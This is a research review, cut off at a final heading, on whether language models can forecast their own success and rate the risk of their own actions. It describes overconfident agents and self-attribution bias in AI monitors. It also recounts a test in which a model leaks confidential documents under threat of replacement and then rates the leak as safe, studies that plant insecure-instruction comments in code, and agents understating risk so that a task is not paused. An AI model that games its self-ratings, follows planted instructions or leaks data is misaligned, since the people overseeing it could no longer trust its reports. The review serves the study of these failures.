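A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single result can't show whether a label like "can do" was right. Suppose a developer defines "can do" as at least an 80% chance of success, "cannot" as at most 20%, and "might" as anything in between. An agent labels four tasks, and the developer then runs it ten times on each, starting fresh each time.

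| Task | Label | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function throughout a project | Can do | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Fix a time-zone bug | Can do | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| Speed up a database query | Might | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Rewrite the application in another language | Cannot | 0 | 0% to 28% |

The results are conclusive for only one of the four labels. "Can do" was too high for the time-zone bug, because the whole interval falls within the "might" range. The agent looks too cautious about the database query, but nine successes would not be surprising at a success rate of 70%. Ten successes or ten failures in a row aren't quite enough to confirm a label, which would take 16.

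Trying many tasks once each and comparing the overall success rate with the label takes fewer runs than repeating each task. If the agent labels 100 tasks "might" and completes 50, the label is calibrated. But the developer has to repeat the same tasks to find out whether the agent has an even chance at each one, or always succeeds at 50 and always fails at the rest. In the second case, a better forecaster would have labelled half the tasks "can do" and half "cannot".

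The rule for combining attempts also changes what a label means. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts at each question. They counted a maths problem as within a model's ability if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt would meet the maths rule 67% of the time and the science rule 6% of the time. A model can therefore be correct to label a maths problem "can solve" and still fail most single attempts at it.

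### Overconfidence before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on how well models forecast their own success. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers told the model not to solve the task, warned it that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked for its chance of solving the task in one attempt. The model attempted the task separately. They tested Llama, GPT and Claude models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off so that the models couldn't work out a solution before giving a forecast.

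Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, though the paper shows individual scores only in charts.

Barkan and colleagues then ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Stronger Llama and GPT models were not consistently less overconfident or better at discrimination than weaker ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in ability, and AUROC seemed to rise from a low level. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

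Overconfidence can fall simply because a model gets better at the tasks. A model that predicts a 90% chance of success on every task is 50 points overconfident if it solves 40% of them, but only 30 points overconfident if it solves 60%. The apparent rise in AUROC is therefore the more interesting part of the Claude trend.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, also found little benefit from reasoning. They had models sort groups of four questions by how hard each would be for the model itself. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% versus 80.1%).

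This is weaker evidence about forecasting success than it seems. The true order put right answers before wrong ones and broke ties by length, with shorter responses first. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly, about four fifths of pairs are both right or both wrong, so only length decides their order. The test therefore mostly measured how well the reasoning models predicted length.

### Forecasts during and after long tasks

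Barkan and colleagues expected a model's forecasts to improve during a long task, as it gathers information about the problem. In another experiment, they had models try to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and estimate their chance of success after every tool call (a command or other action). The models had up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks. The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 twice because they ran it with and without reasoning.

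All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose over the first few steps because they quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to complete. It then dropped below its starting point as their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Several of the models were again much better at telling the two groups of tasks apart when they reflected on the work they had submitted.

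By contrast, AUROC rose for most OpenAI models as they worked. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after the first step. GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, was the only one that became much less overconfident.

Reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse. GPT-5.1 running without reasoning was one of the four models that improved, but it did not improve when it ran with a medium amount of reasoning. Barkan and colleagues had expected training in reasoning to make models better at noticing when they were going wrong.

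*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted the task. Another copy, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success from the task and the existing code, from a partial record of the work, or from the finished patch.

| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
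|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were very overconfident, and seeing the patch did not help them tell good work from bad. If anything, the forecasts made without the patch were better. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are not statistically significant, but it is still surprising that the reviewers didn't do clearly better, since they had the patch and everything the forecasters had.

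A finished answer can mislead a reviewer, although forecasting may be harder in principle. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one example, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent needed the exact name of a browser setting and couldn't look it up. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a patch that seemed logical, but the patch failed.

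Telling reviewers to search for bugs reduced their overconfidence. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but this gain wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so recalibrating its original estimates would have worked about as well.

Confidence also changed during the work, but the change didn't predict success well. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded. In Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models, confidence rose instead. Those models were rating work they were still doing, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model rate unfinished work it hadn't done itself. The models and tasks differed too, so it isn't clear which difference explains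 the opposite trends.

For agents that do long research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) reaches the similarly pessimistic conclusion that early uncertainty cannot predict failure, whether measured by stated confidence, token probabilities or the consistency of answers. The paper notes that agents often abandon one line of search for another. An agent's early doubts may therefore concern an approach it later drops.

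*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports more optimistic results. Hathidara trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of eventually succeeding at the task. The training used the Brier score to reward confidence close to the final outcome. The tasks came from two text-based game environments, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and a simulated online shop, WebShop. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop.

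Part of this gain is less useful than it looks, because a simple formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in both game environments. An agent that has taken many steps without finishing is probably going to fail, and detecting that doesn't require self-knowledge. After Hathidara removed the part of the ratings that these two measures could explain, the trained agent still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent was near 0.5. The training had therefore taught the agent more than to track step count and output length.

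Hathidara then trained the agent on live tasks and compared several attempts at each one. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would succeed. For a task that such an agent completes about half the time, "might" may be the most informative label it can give.

### Acting on a forecast

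A good forecast is useful only if the model acts on it. In Barkan and colleagues' remaining experiment, the model received nine contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for a correct solution to a BigCodeBench task and charged $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code and then learned whether the code worked.

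The tasks were split evenly between ones every model had solved and ones every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract. This design makes the game fair between models, but it doesn't test whether a model knows its own limits, because a model could do well by knowing only which tasks are hard for models in general.

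Only some models learned from their failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot. But every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, although it could do only half the tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more even though its AUROC didn't improve. It could already rank contracts by how likely it was to succeed, but overconfidence had kept it from using that ability. A model that accepts every contract doesn't use its ranking. If it accepts only the half it is most confident about, and 70% of those succeed, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 20 cents per contract offered.

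Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational, given their inflated estimates. In nearly all cases, the model accepted a contract if its stated chance of success was above a threshold and declined it otherwise. The threshold could depend on how much money the model had made so far.

The researchers used these thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining must be equally attractive. If breaking even is worth 0 and being $1 ahead is worth 1, then being $1 behind is worth −p/(1 − p). For example, a threshold of 80% gives −4, which means losing a dollar is four times as bad as winning one is good. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

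This is a lenient test of rationality. The researchers checked that the calculated values always increase with the amount of money, as a rational agent's should, but any set of thresholds between 0 and 1 produces increasing values. The experiment therefore shows only that the models applied their thresholds consistently.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports less favourable results. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer or refuse difficult four-choice science questions under scoring rules stated in the prompt. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8, and a refusal scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only above 89% confidence. In the harshest version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. A model with any doubt should then refuse, but the three models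 refused only 6%, 7% and 42% of the questions. They made the opposite mistake much less often, refusing 1% to 6% of questions when even a random guess would have gained points on average.

The models could apply the rules in a simpler setting. When the researchers replaced the questions with four boxes, one of which contained a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time under the harshest rule. The researchers also read 100 responses from each setting and found that the models had calculated expected values in 95 of those about boxes but only 4 of those about science questions.

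The researchers then split the work into three separate calls to the model, one for the answer, one for its confidence and one for the decision. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, this raised the average score of six models on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. That is still worse than refusing every question, which would score 0.

The two studies seem to disagree mostly because of their designs. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One important difference is that Barkan and colleagues compared each choice with the model's own estimate and allowed for any attitude to risk, while *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* compared it with the choice that would maximise the score.

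A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it is 95% confident but right only half the time. With 8 points lost for a wrong answer, it expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points by answering, so answering is rational given its estimate. In fact it loses 3.5 points on average. Conversely, a model in the contract game that accepts only above 80% is consistent, but it is not maximising its expected profit by its own estimates, since any chance above 50% is worth taking. (Because the estimates were inflated, this caution probably made the models money.)

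Overconfidence can't explain every mistake, though. In one response quoted in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a model reasons that the possible loss of 8 points outweighs the possible gain even at 95% confidence, although answering was the better choice by its own estimate.

The payoffs probably account for much of the rest. They stayed fixed in the contract game, with an intuitive break-even point of 50%, whereas the other study kept changing the break-even point. Barkan and colleagues also had the model state its chances just before it chose, but this probably mattered less. When *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* asked for the answer, confidence and decision in a single response, the average score barely changed, from −3.47 to −3.43. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also points to the payoffs, since its models abstained too rarely when the penalty rose. A developer who sees an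 agent decline sensibly under one penalty for failure should therefore test it under others.

### Predicting replies and setting limits

Models are also poor at predicting other features of their own behaviour. In another part of the Self-Execution Benchmark, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a new session, it predicted which of several given words had been on its list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Even this may overstate its self-knowledge, because most of the given words were not on the lists. A model that always answered "no" would therefore have scored above 50%, and perhaps above 63%.

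Ezra and colleagues also asked models to predict whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of which concerned crime or other dangerous topics. They then gave the model each request and had it judge whether its response contained an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted this correctly only 32% of the time, although badly formatted replies counted as errors and may have lowered its score. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting refusals that didn't happen. Developers therefore still have to test whether a model will help with something dangerous, even if it predicts it will refuse.

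*Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and two smaller models are consistent in judging which tasks they can do. Each model wrote tasks it considered feasible and tasks it considered infeasible, giving a reason for each infeasible task, such as missing context or too much computation. It later received 400 of each kind and either attempted each task or declared it infeasible. The later judgements matched the original ones at most 80% of the time. An infeasible task counted as a match only if the reason also matched.

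The direction of the mistakes depended on the kind of limit. For limits of expertise and computation, every model tended to call a task feasible when writing it and infeasible when attempting it. For missing or incoherent context, four of the five models tended to do the opposite, attempting tasks they had written to be impossible. These results measure consistency rather than ability, because nobody checked whether the attempted solutions were right. A model that wrongly believes both times that it can do a task would still count as consistent.

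### Training models to recognise their limits

Yang and colleagues use the term "capability self-assessment" for a model deciding, before it answers, whether to solve a problem itself or delegate it to a stronger system. Without special training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve nearly all of 722 programming problems itself, though it succeeded on only 68% of single attempts.

Reinforcement learning improved the model's choices between solving a task and delegating it. The model earned 1 point if its choice matched the label from its five earlier attempts, and lost 1 point otherwise. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of one score for "solve" choices and another for "delegate" choices. Each score combines precision, the share of those choices that were correct, with recall, the share of tasks with that label that the model identified. A model that never delegates gets 0 for the "delegate"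 score, however often it is right to solve. Training raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.80 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science.

Training a model can also change the ability it is supposed to predict. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to copy the labels directly, it kept only 13% of its original performance on maths, so it could no longer solve many of the problems labelled "solve". Reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged. To account for such changes, the researchers gave every trained model five new attempts at each test question before judging its choices.

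A model can choose to solve about the right number of problems and still be poor at predicting which ones it can solve. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of the choices were right.

A model could improve in this way just by learning which problems are hard for all models, as Kadavath and colleagues suspected of P(IK). To test this, Yang and colleagues had an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, attempt the same programming problems. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the Qwen models' choices still correlated with their own success at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the Qwen models' own success instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. This suggests that the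 Qwen models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but not much. Comparing them with a model more like Qwen would be a stricter test, since the same problems may be hard for models with similar training.

Yang and colleagues found that, after training, Qwen3-4B made useful choices about which maths problems to answer itself and which to send to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-4B got 69% right on its own, and the larger model got 86%. Together they got 80% when Qwen3-4B chose which problems to send, compared with 72% when the researchers sent the same number at random.

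It isn't clear how well this works for larger models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning raised its macro-F1 on science only from 0.45 to 0.57. Fine-tuning the model on its own explanations achieved 0.61 but made it worse at answering the questions.

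## Rating the risk of the model's own actions

Agents also have to rate their own actions, and OpenHands agents do so while writing each command. Khullar and colleagues tested whether rating their own actions makes models too lenient. They define self-attribution bias as a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

### The same action in three places

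The researchers showed models the same action in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and rates it within one response, much as OpenHands does. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline format, the user pastes the patch into a new conversation, with no sign that the model wrote it.

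They also varied who had actually produced the action. In an on-policy test, the model rates something it has just produced. In an off-policy test, it rates something produced by another model or a person, which the researchers may insert into the conversation as if the model had written it.

The paper counts ten models but lists eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

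Two of the main tests involved code. In the test of correctness ratings, the models wrote patches for real software problems from SWE-bench that an older Llama model had failed to solve. They rated each patch from 0 to 10 (or from 1 to 10, according to the printed prompts), and the projects' own tests were used to check whether it worked. In the test of risk ratings, the researchers planted comments in the code that asked for something insecure and were made to look as if they came from the project's maintainers. They kept only the patches that followed the planted instruction, then asked the model how risky each one was and whether to approve it.

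The other two involved using a computer. In one, the model rated actions, all off-policy, in the 200 situations with phishing emails, malware pop-ups and the like. In the other, the model worked as an email assistant under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. Smaller tests used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

### What changed when the action was the model's own

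For patch correctness, AUROC (here, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one) was 0.99 at baseline. It fell to 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. The models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones.

The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished patches for harder problems, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Perhaps many of the failing patches behind the 0.99 were obviously broken, or the models had seen the official fixes in training. A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' summary of their study noticed that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much weaker GPT-5 nano, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative. The drop from 0.99 is therefore better evidence than the scores themselves, and a developer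 shouldn't expect a self-review to reach even 0.89 in practice.

In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the patch was presented as the model's own work. This ratio alone doesn't show how serious the problem is, since the approval rate could have risen from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

The largest changes came in the computer-use tests, where models sometimes reversed their ratings completely, as Claude Opus 4 did with the leaked documents. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. The researchers left out cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. Including those cases might make the bias look smaller, because a model that disowns an action isn't being lenient about it.

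The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it rated insecure patches, and found no consistent change in the bias. Where longer reasoning did weaken the bias, they suspect the patch looked less like something the model had just produced, because the hidden reasoning is missing from the conversation when the model gives its rating.

### From ratings to bands

Khullar and colleagues collected numerical risk ratings, which are easy to convert to broad categories, for example by counting 0 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as high. Suppose the email assistant forwards a confidential document to someone outside the company. In a fresh conversation, Claude Opus 4 rates this action 9, so a system that reports high-risk actions would alert a person. When the same action appears as the model's own earlier step, the model rates it 0, which is low risk, and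 the system would not alert anyone.

Smaller shifts change the band only when they cross a boundary. An action whose rating drops from 10 to 7 stays in the high band, while one that drops from 7 to 6 becomes medium, which OpenHands allows by default. Bands therefore hide some of the bias, but the rest changes decisions. The study's closest equivalent to a coarse scale was the choice to approve, block or escalate a patch, which produced the fivefold increase.

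### Why the average shift can mislead

A developer can easily correct for a bias that raises every rating equally, just as they can for poor calibration. A bias that raises only the ratings of bad work is much harder to fix, even if the average shift is the same, because it harms discrimination. Here is a made-up example with four working patches and four failing ones, rated for correctness from 0 to 10.

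| Ratings | Working patches | Failing patches | Average shift | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | none | 1.00 |
| Every rating rises by 1 | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Failing patches rise by 2 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | +1 | 0.84 |

In a fresh conversation, accepting every patch rated at least 7 lets through all the working patches and none of the failing ones. If all the ratings rise by 1, one failing patch gets through, but raising the threshold to 8 fixes this. If only the failing patches get higher ratings, two of the four get through. The developer would have to raise the threshold to 9 to stop them, which would also reject three of the four working patches.

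Discrimination got worse in the correctness test, as in the last row. The risk test can't show which kind of shift occurred, because the researchers removed every patch that didn't follow the planted instruction. Models might have become just as lenient about secure patches, in which case a stricter threshold would solve much of the problem.

Another limitation of the computer-use results is that the researchers judged which ratings were too low using their own estimates of the true risk, which others may dispute. The shift between formats doesn't depend on those estimates, because it is the difference between a model's ratings of the same action.

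### Why tests on fixed examples look better

Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks an agent's actions, on a fixed set of examples. This is convenient because every monitor sees the same examples and people have to establish the ground truth only once. But the examples usually come from other models or from people, so the test is off-policy.

In the correctness test, off-policy AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 on-policy. A developer who tested only on fixed examples would see no problem with either format, and would also choose the wrong threshold. In the made-up example, if they chose a threshold of 7 from the fresh ratings, they would expect to stop every failing patch but would approve half of them once the model was rating its own work.

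The paper is unclear about which model gave the ratings behind these figures. In the text, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4, but in a figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own patches on-policy and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches off-policy. If the caption is right, part of the gap between on-policy and off-policy results could be due to Claude being better at judging GPT-5's code than GPT-5 is. This doesn't affect the drop from the on-policy baseline of 0.99, as long as the same model gave the ratings in all three formats.

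The paper has other evidence that fixed examples miss the bias. The researchers had models rate one another's patches and compared the previous-turn ratings with the baseline for each pair. The shift was largest when a model rated its own patch and often close to zero when it rated another model's. The exception was the computer-use test, where ratings shifted even though the models hadn't produced any of the actions. Fixed examples can therefore reveal some of the bias, but a good result on them doesn't rule it out.

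A realistic test would have the agent produce its own actions and rate them in the format the finished product will use. It is hard to get enough bad actions this way, which is why the researchers planted instructions. Inserting someone else's bad actions into the agent's replies is not a full substitute, because models sometimes notice. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised inserted text that contradicted its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases.

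### The phishing link and the author's name

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an anonymous workshop paper with the same illustration and largely the same set of models, had already reported the effect. According to its abstract, models made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. In the full paper, the average risk rating across 65 high-risk situations fell from 82 out of 100 before the action to 61 after it, a drop of about 20 points, or 25% of the original rating. On the bands used above, the average would fall from high to medium.

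In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, the models saw the action on their own side of the conversation. The researchers noted that changing the baseline wording, for example to say that another model wrote the item, made little difference. The paper's abstract makes it sound as if the named author caused the change in ratings, because it describes comparing the model's own action with one "supposedly written by another model".

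The 2026 paper separately tested the effect of naming the author of an insecure patch. In new conversations, the researchers told a model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or gave no author. Each model's average ratings in these three cases were typically within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. Models rated the risk much lower when the patch appeared as their own previous work. The two papers are compatible, since the phishing result also depended on where the action appeared.

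It is unclear from the two papers which format is worse. Both describe the same-turn effect as the strongest, and the same-turn format did lower AUROC more. But the workshop paper's table shows a larger drop in the previous-turn format (20.4 points) than in the same-turn format (15.6 points), and in the later paper, approval of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format.

The workshop paper's results for essays about ethical dilemmas are harder to interpret. Models lowered their harm ratings in about a third of previous-turn cases according to the text, but in 57% according to the table. By average shift, seven of the ten models judged essays more harshly when the conversation attributed the essays to them, so the bias is less general than the title suggests.

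Other research has found that telling a model who produced something does affect its ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Some prompts called a set "your own selection" and others attributed it to another language model. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not the label was true.

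This finding differs from the 2026 paper's less than it appears to. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, while half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Both experiments suggest that naming the author has a small effect, and Chae and colleagues had enough ratings to measure it precisely. They also found that the effect differs between models. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores when told a selection was its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores when told the selection was another model's. In a further test on research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

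### Self-preference is a different bias

Self-attribution bias occurs when a model rates the same action differently depending on where the action appears. Self-preference occurs when a model favours its own text over equally good text from other sources, even when it isn't told who wrote what. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people better than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, self-preference increased with it.

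More recent work suggests that much of the apparent self-preference has another cause. A judge that answered a maths question wrongly is likely to prefer its own wrong answer to another model's right one, because it repeats its mistake when judging. It might well prefer the same wrong answer if another model had given it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for other models' wrong answers. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after this correction.

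Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they removed the labels. Each model had chosen 20 story ideas from a shared list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point, but nearly all the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, models favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

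These biases need different remedies. Moving a patch to a new conversation removes the suggestion that the reviewer wrote it, but doesn't stop the reviewer from favoring its style or overlooking a mistake the reviewer would also make.

### Recognition, commitment or format

Models may show self-attribution bias because they are gentler about anything on their own side of the conversation, whoever wrote it. The computer-use results support this explanation, since ratings fell for actions the models hadn't produced. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also supports it, having compared how models handle the same error when a user presents it and when it appears in their own output. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4%, meaning that it often missed errors in its own output that it could correct when a user presented them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive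 Generation* (2026) reports that the earlier research found an average blind spot of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

Models were much less lenient about other models' patches in the same position, so format alone can't explain the coding results. This suggests that models recognise their own work in some way. But recognition isn't enough either, because Khullar and colleagues found little sign in baseline ratings that models were more lenient about their own patches than about others'. The bias appeared when a patch was both the model's own and on its side of the conversation.

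The researchers compare this to commitment in people, who tend to defend a choice once they have made it. Similarly, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to keep its original answer when it could see that answer, but not when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. But in *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models were on average 7.1 percentage points more likely to change an answer when the prompt presented the argument against that answer as the model's own earlier reasoning.

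However, a language model's commitment can't depend on a private memory of having chosen. The model has only the text of the conversation and any hidden reasoning that is still available. If someone inserted exactly the patch it would have written, it would process the same text and give the same range of ratings. The difference in how it rates its own patches and other models' must therefore come from features of the text, such as the style or how naturally the patch follows from what came before. "Commitment" describes the behaviour without identifying a cause separate from recognition and format.

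The lead-up to the action may also affect the rating, as the first commenter on the researchers' summary suggested. A planted comment that persuaded a model to write insecure code could also influence its rating of that code if the comment is still in the conversation. Researchers could test this by copying the whole lead-up into a new conversation and presenting the code there as someone else's. None of these explanations requires the model to misreport on purpose.

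### Rating in a fresh conversation

The simplest remedy is to have the model rate the action in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and their baseline is direct evidence that it removes the leniency they measured. A new conversation takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the model has to read the material again instead of reusing stored computations.

The evidence from ordinary reviewing is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors inserted into a total of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The study scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of errors found. Reviewing in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and reviewing a second time in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%,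 not significantly worse than the fresh one.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session had a clear advantage over the single review. Song withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run might not be genuine model output, and that the fresh session had ranked first in only one of three runs. The study is also a poor test of self-attribution bias, because the errors were inserted rather than made by the model. Fresh sessions might help more when a model reviews its own mistakes.

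Models can be poor reviewers even in a fresh conversation. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without saying who wrote them. The models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were right 53% of the time on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

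More effort seems to help a reviewer in a fresh conversation, although it didn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review 90 patches written by other agents. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share at any setting. The wrong patches were hard to judge because they had passed the benchmark's original tests, and most failed only stricter ones. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter tests may have checked for something the task didn't require. Two of the researchers work on a product that uses AI reviewers.

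### Using a different model

A different model can't mistake the action for its own, and it may not share the misunderstanding that caused an error. A fresh copy of the same model may misread the request in the same way as the copy that wrote the code.

A second model may not be a good reviewer, however. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, none of the ten models was good at telling right code from wrong, and the Claude models accepted most of the wrong code. Replacing a GPT reviewer with one of these Claude models could therefore let more mistakes through. A model from the same family as the original may also share many of its weaknesses.

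*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 review work from a single other model. If a second model does better in this design, the reason could be that it is independent or that it is more capable. Separating these explanations requires each model to review both its own work and the others', as in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues and Cuadron and Gupta.

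For code, an outside check may help more than either kind of review. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents sequences of 20 related requests, the agents completed 51% of the sequences on their own. This rose to 59% when the agents were told each time their work failed hidden tests and had one chance to repair it. An agent about to forward a confidential email has no equivalent test, so who rates the action, and in which conversation, matters more there.

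## Honesty, incentives and gaming

Suppose an agent labels forwarding an email as low risk, and the email turns out to contain confidential documents. There are three possible reasons for the false label. The agent may not have known that the documents were confidential. It may have known but rated the action leniently because the action was presented as its own, which is self-attribution bias. Or it may treat such leaks as dangerous in every other situation but have called this one low risk because a high rating would have blocked the action.

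The remedy for an inaccurate self-rating depends on the cause. An agent that lacks information needs more of it. Ignorance probably causes many false "can do" labels, since Barkan and colleagues found that models remained overconfident about their abilities after repeated failures. A biased agent may rate itself more accurately in a fresh conversation. Neither remedy works if the agent bases its rating on the consequences, because it already has the information it needs. In that case, someone has to check the ratings or change their consequences.

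A model's rating can depend on its consequences without anything like a human intention to deceive. If a developer trains an agent by rewarding finished tasks, and a high rating pauses the task, responses with a medium rating will earn more reward on average. Training will make those responses more common even if the model never reasons about the pause. Researchers therefore study behaviour, testing whether a model's report departs from what it otherwise treats as true and whether this happens when the model has something to gain.

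### Asking without pressure first

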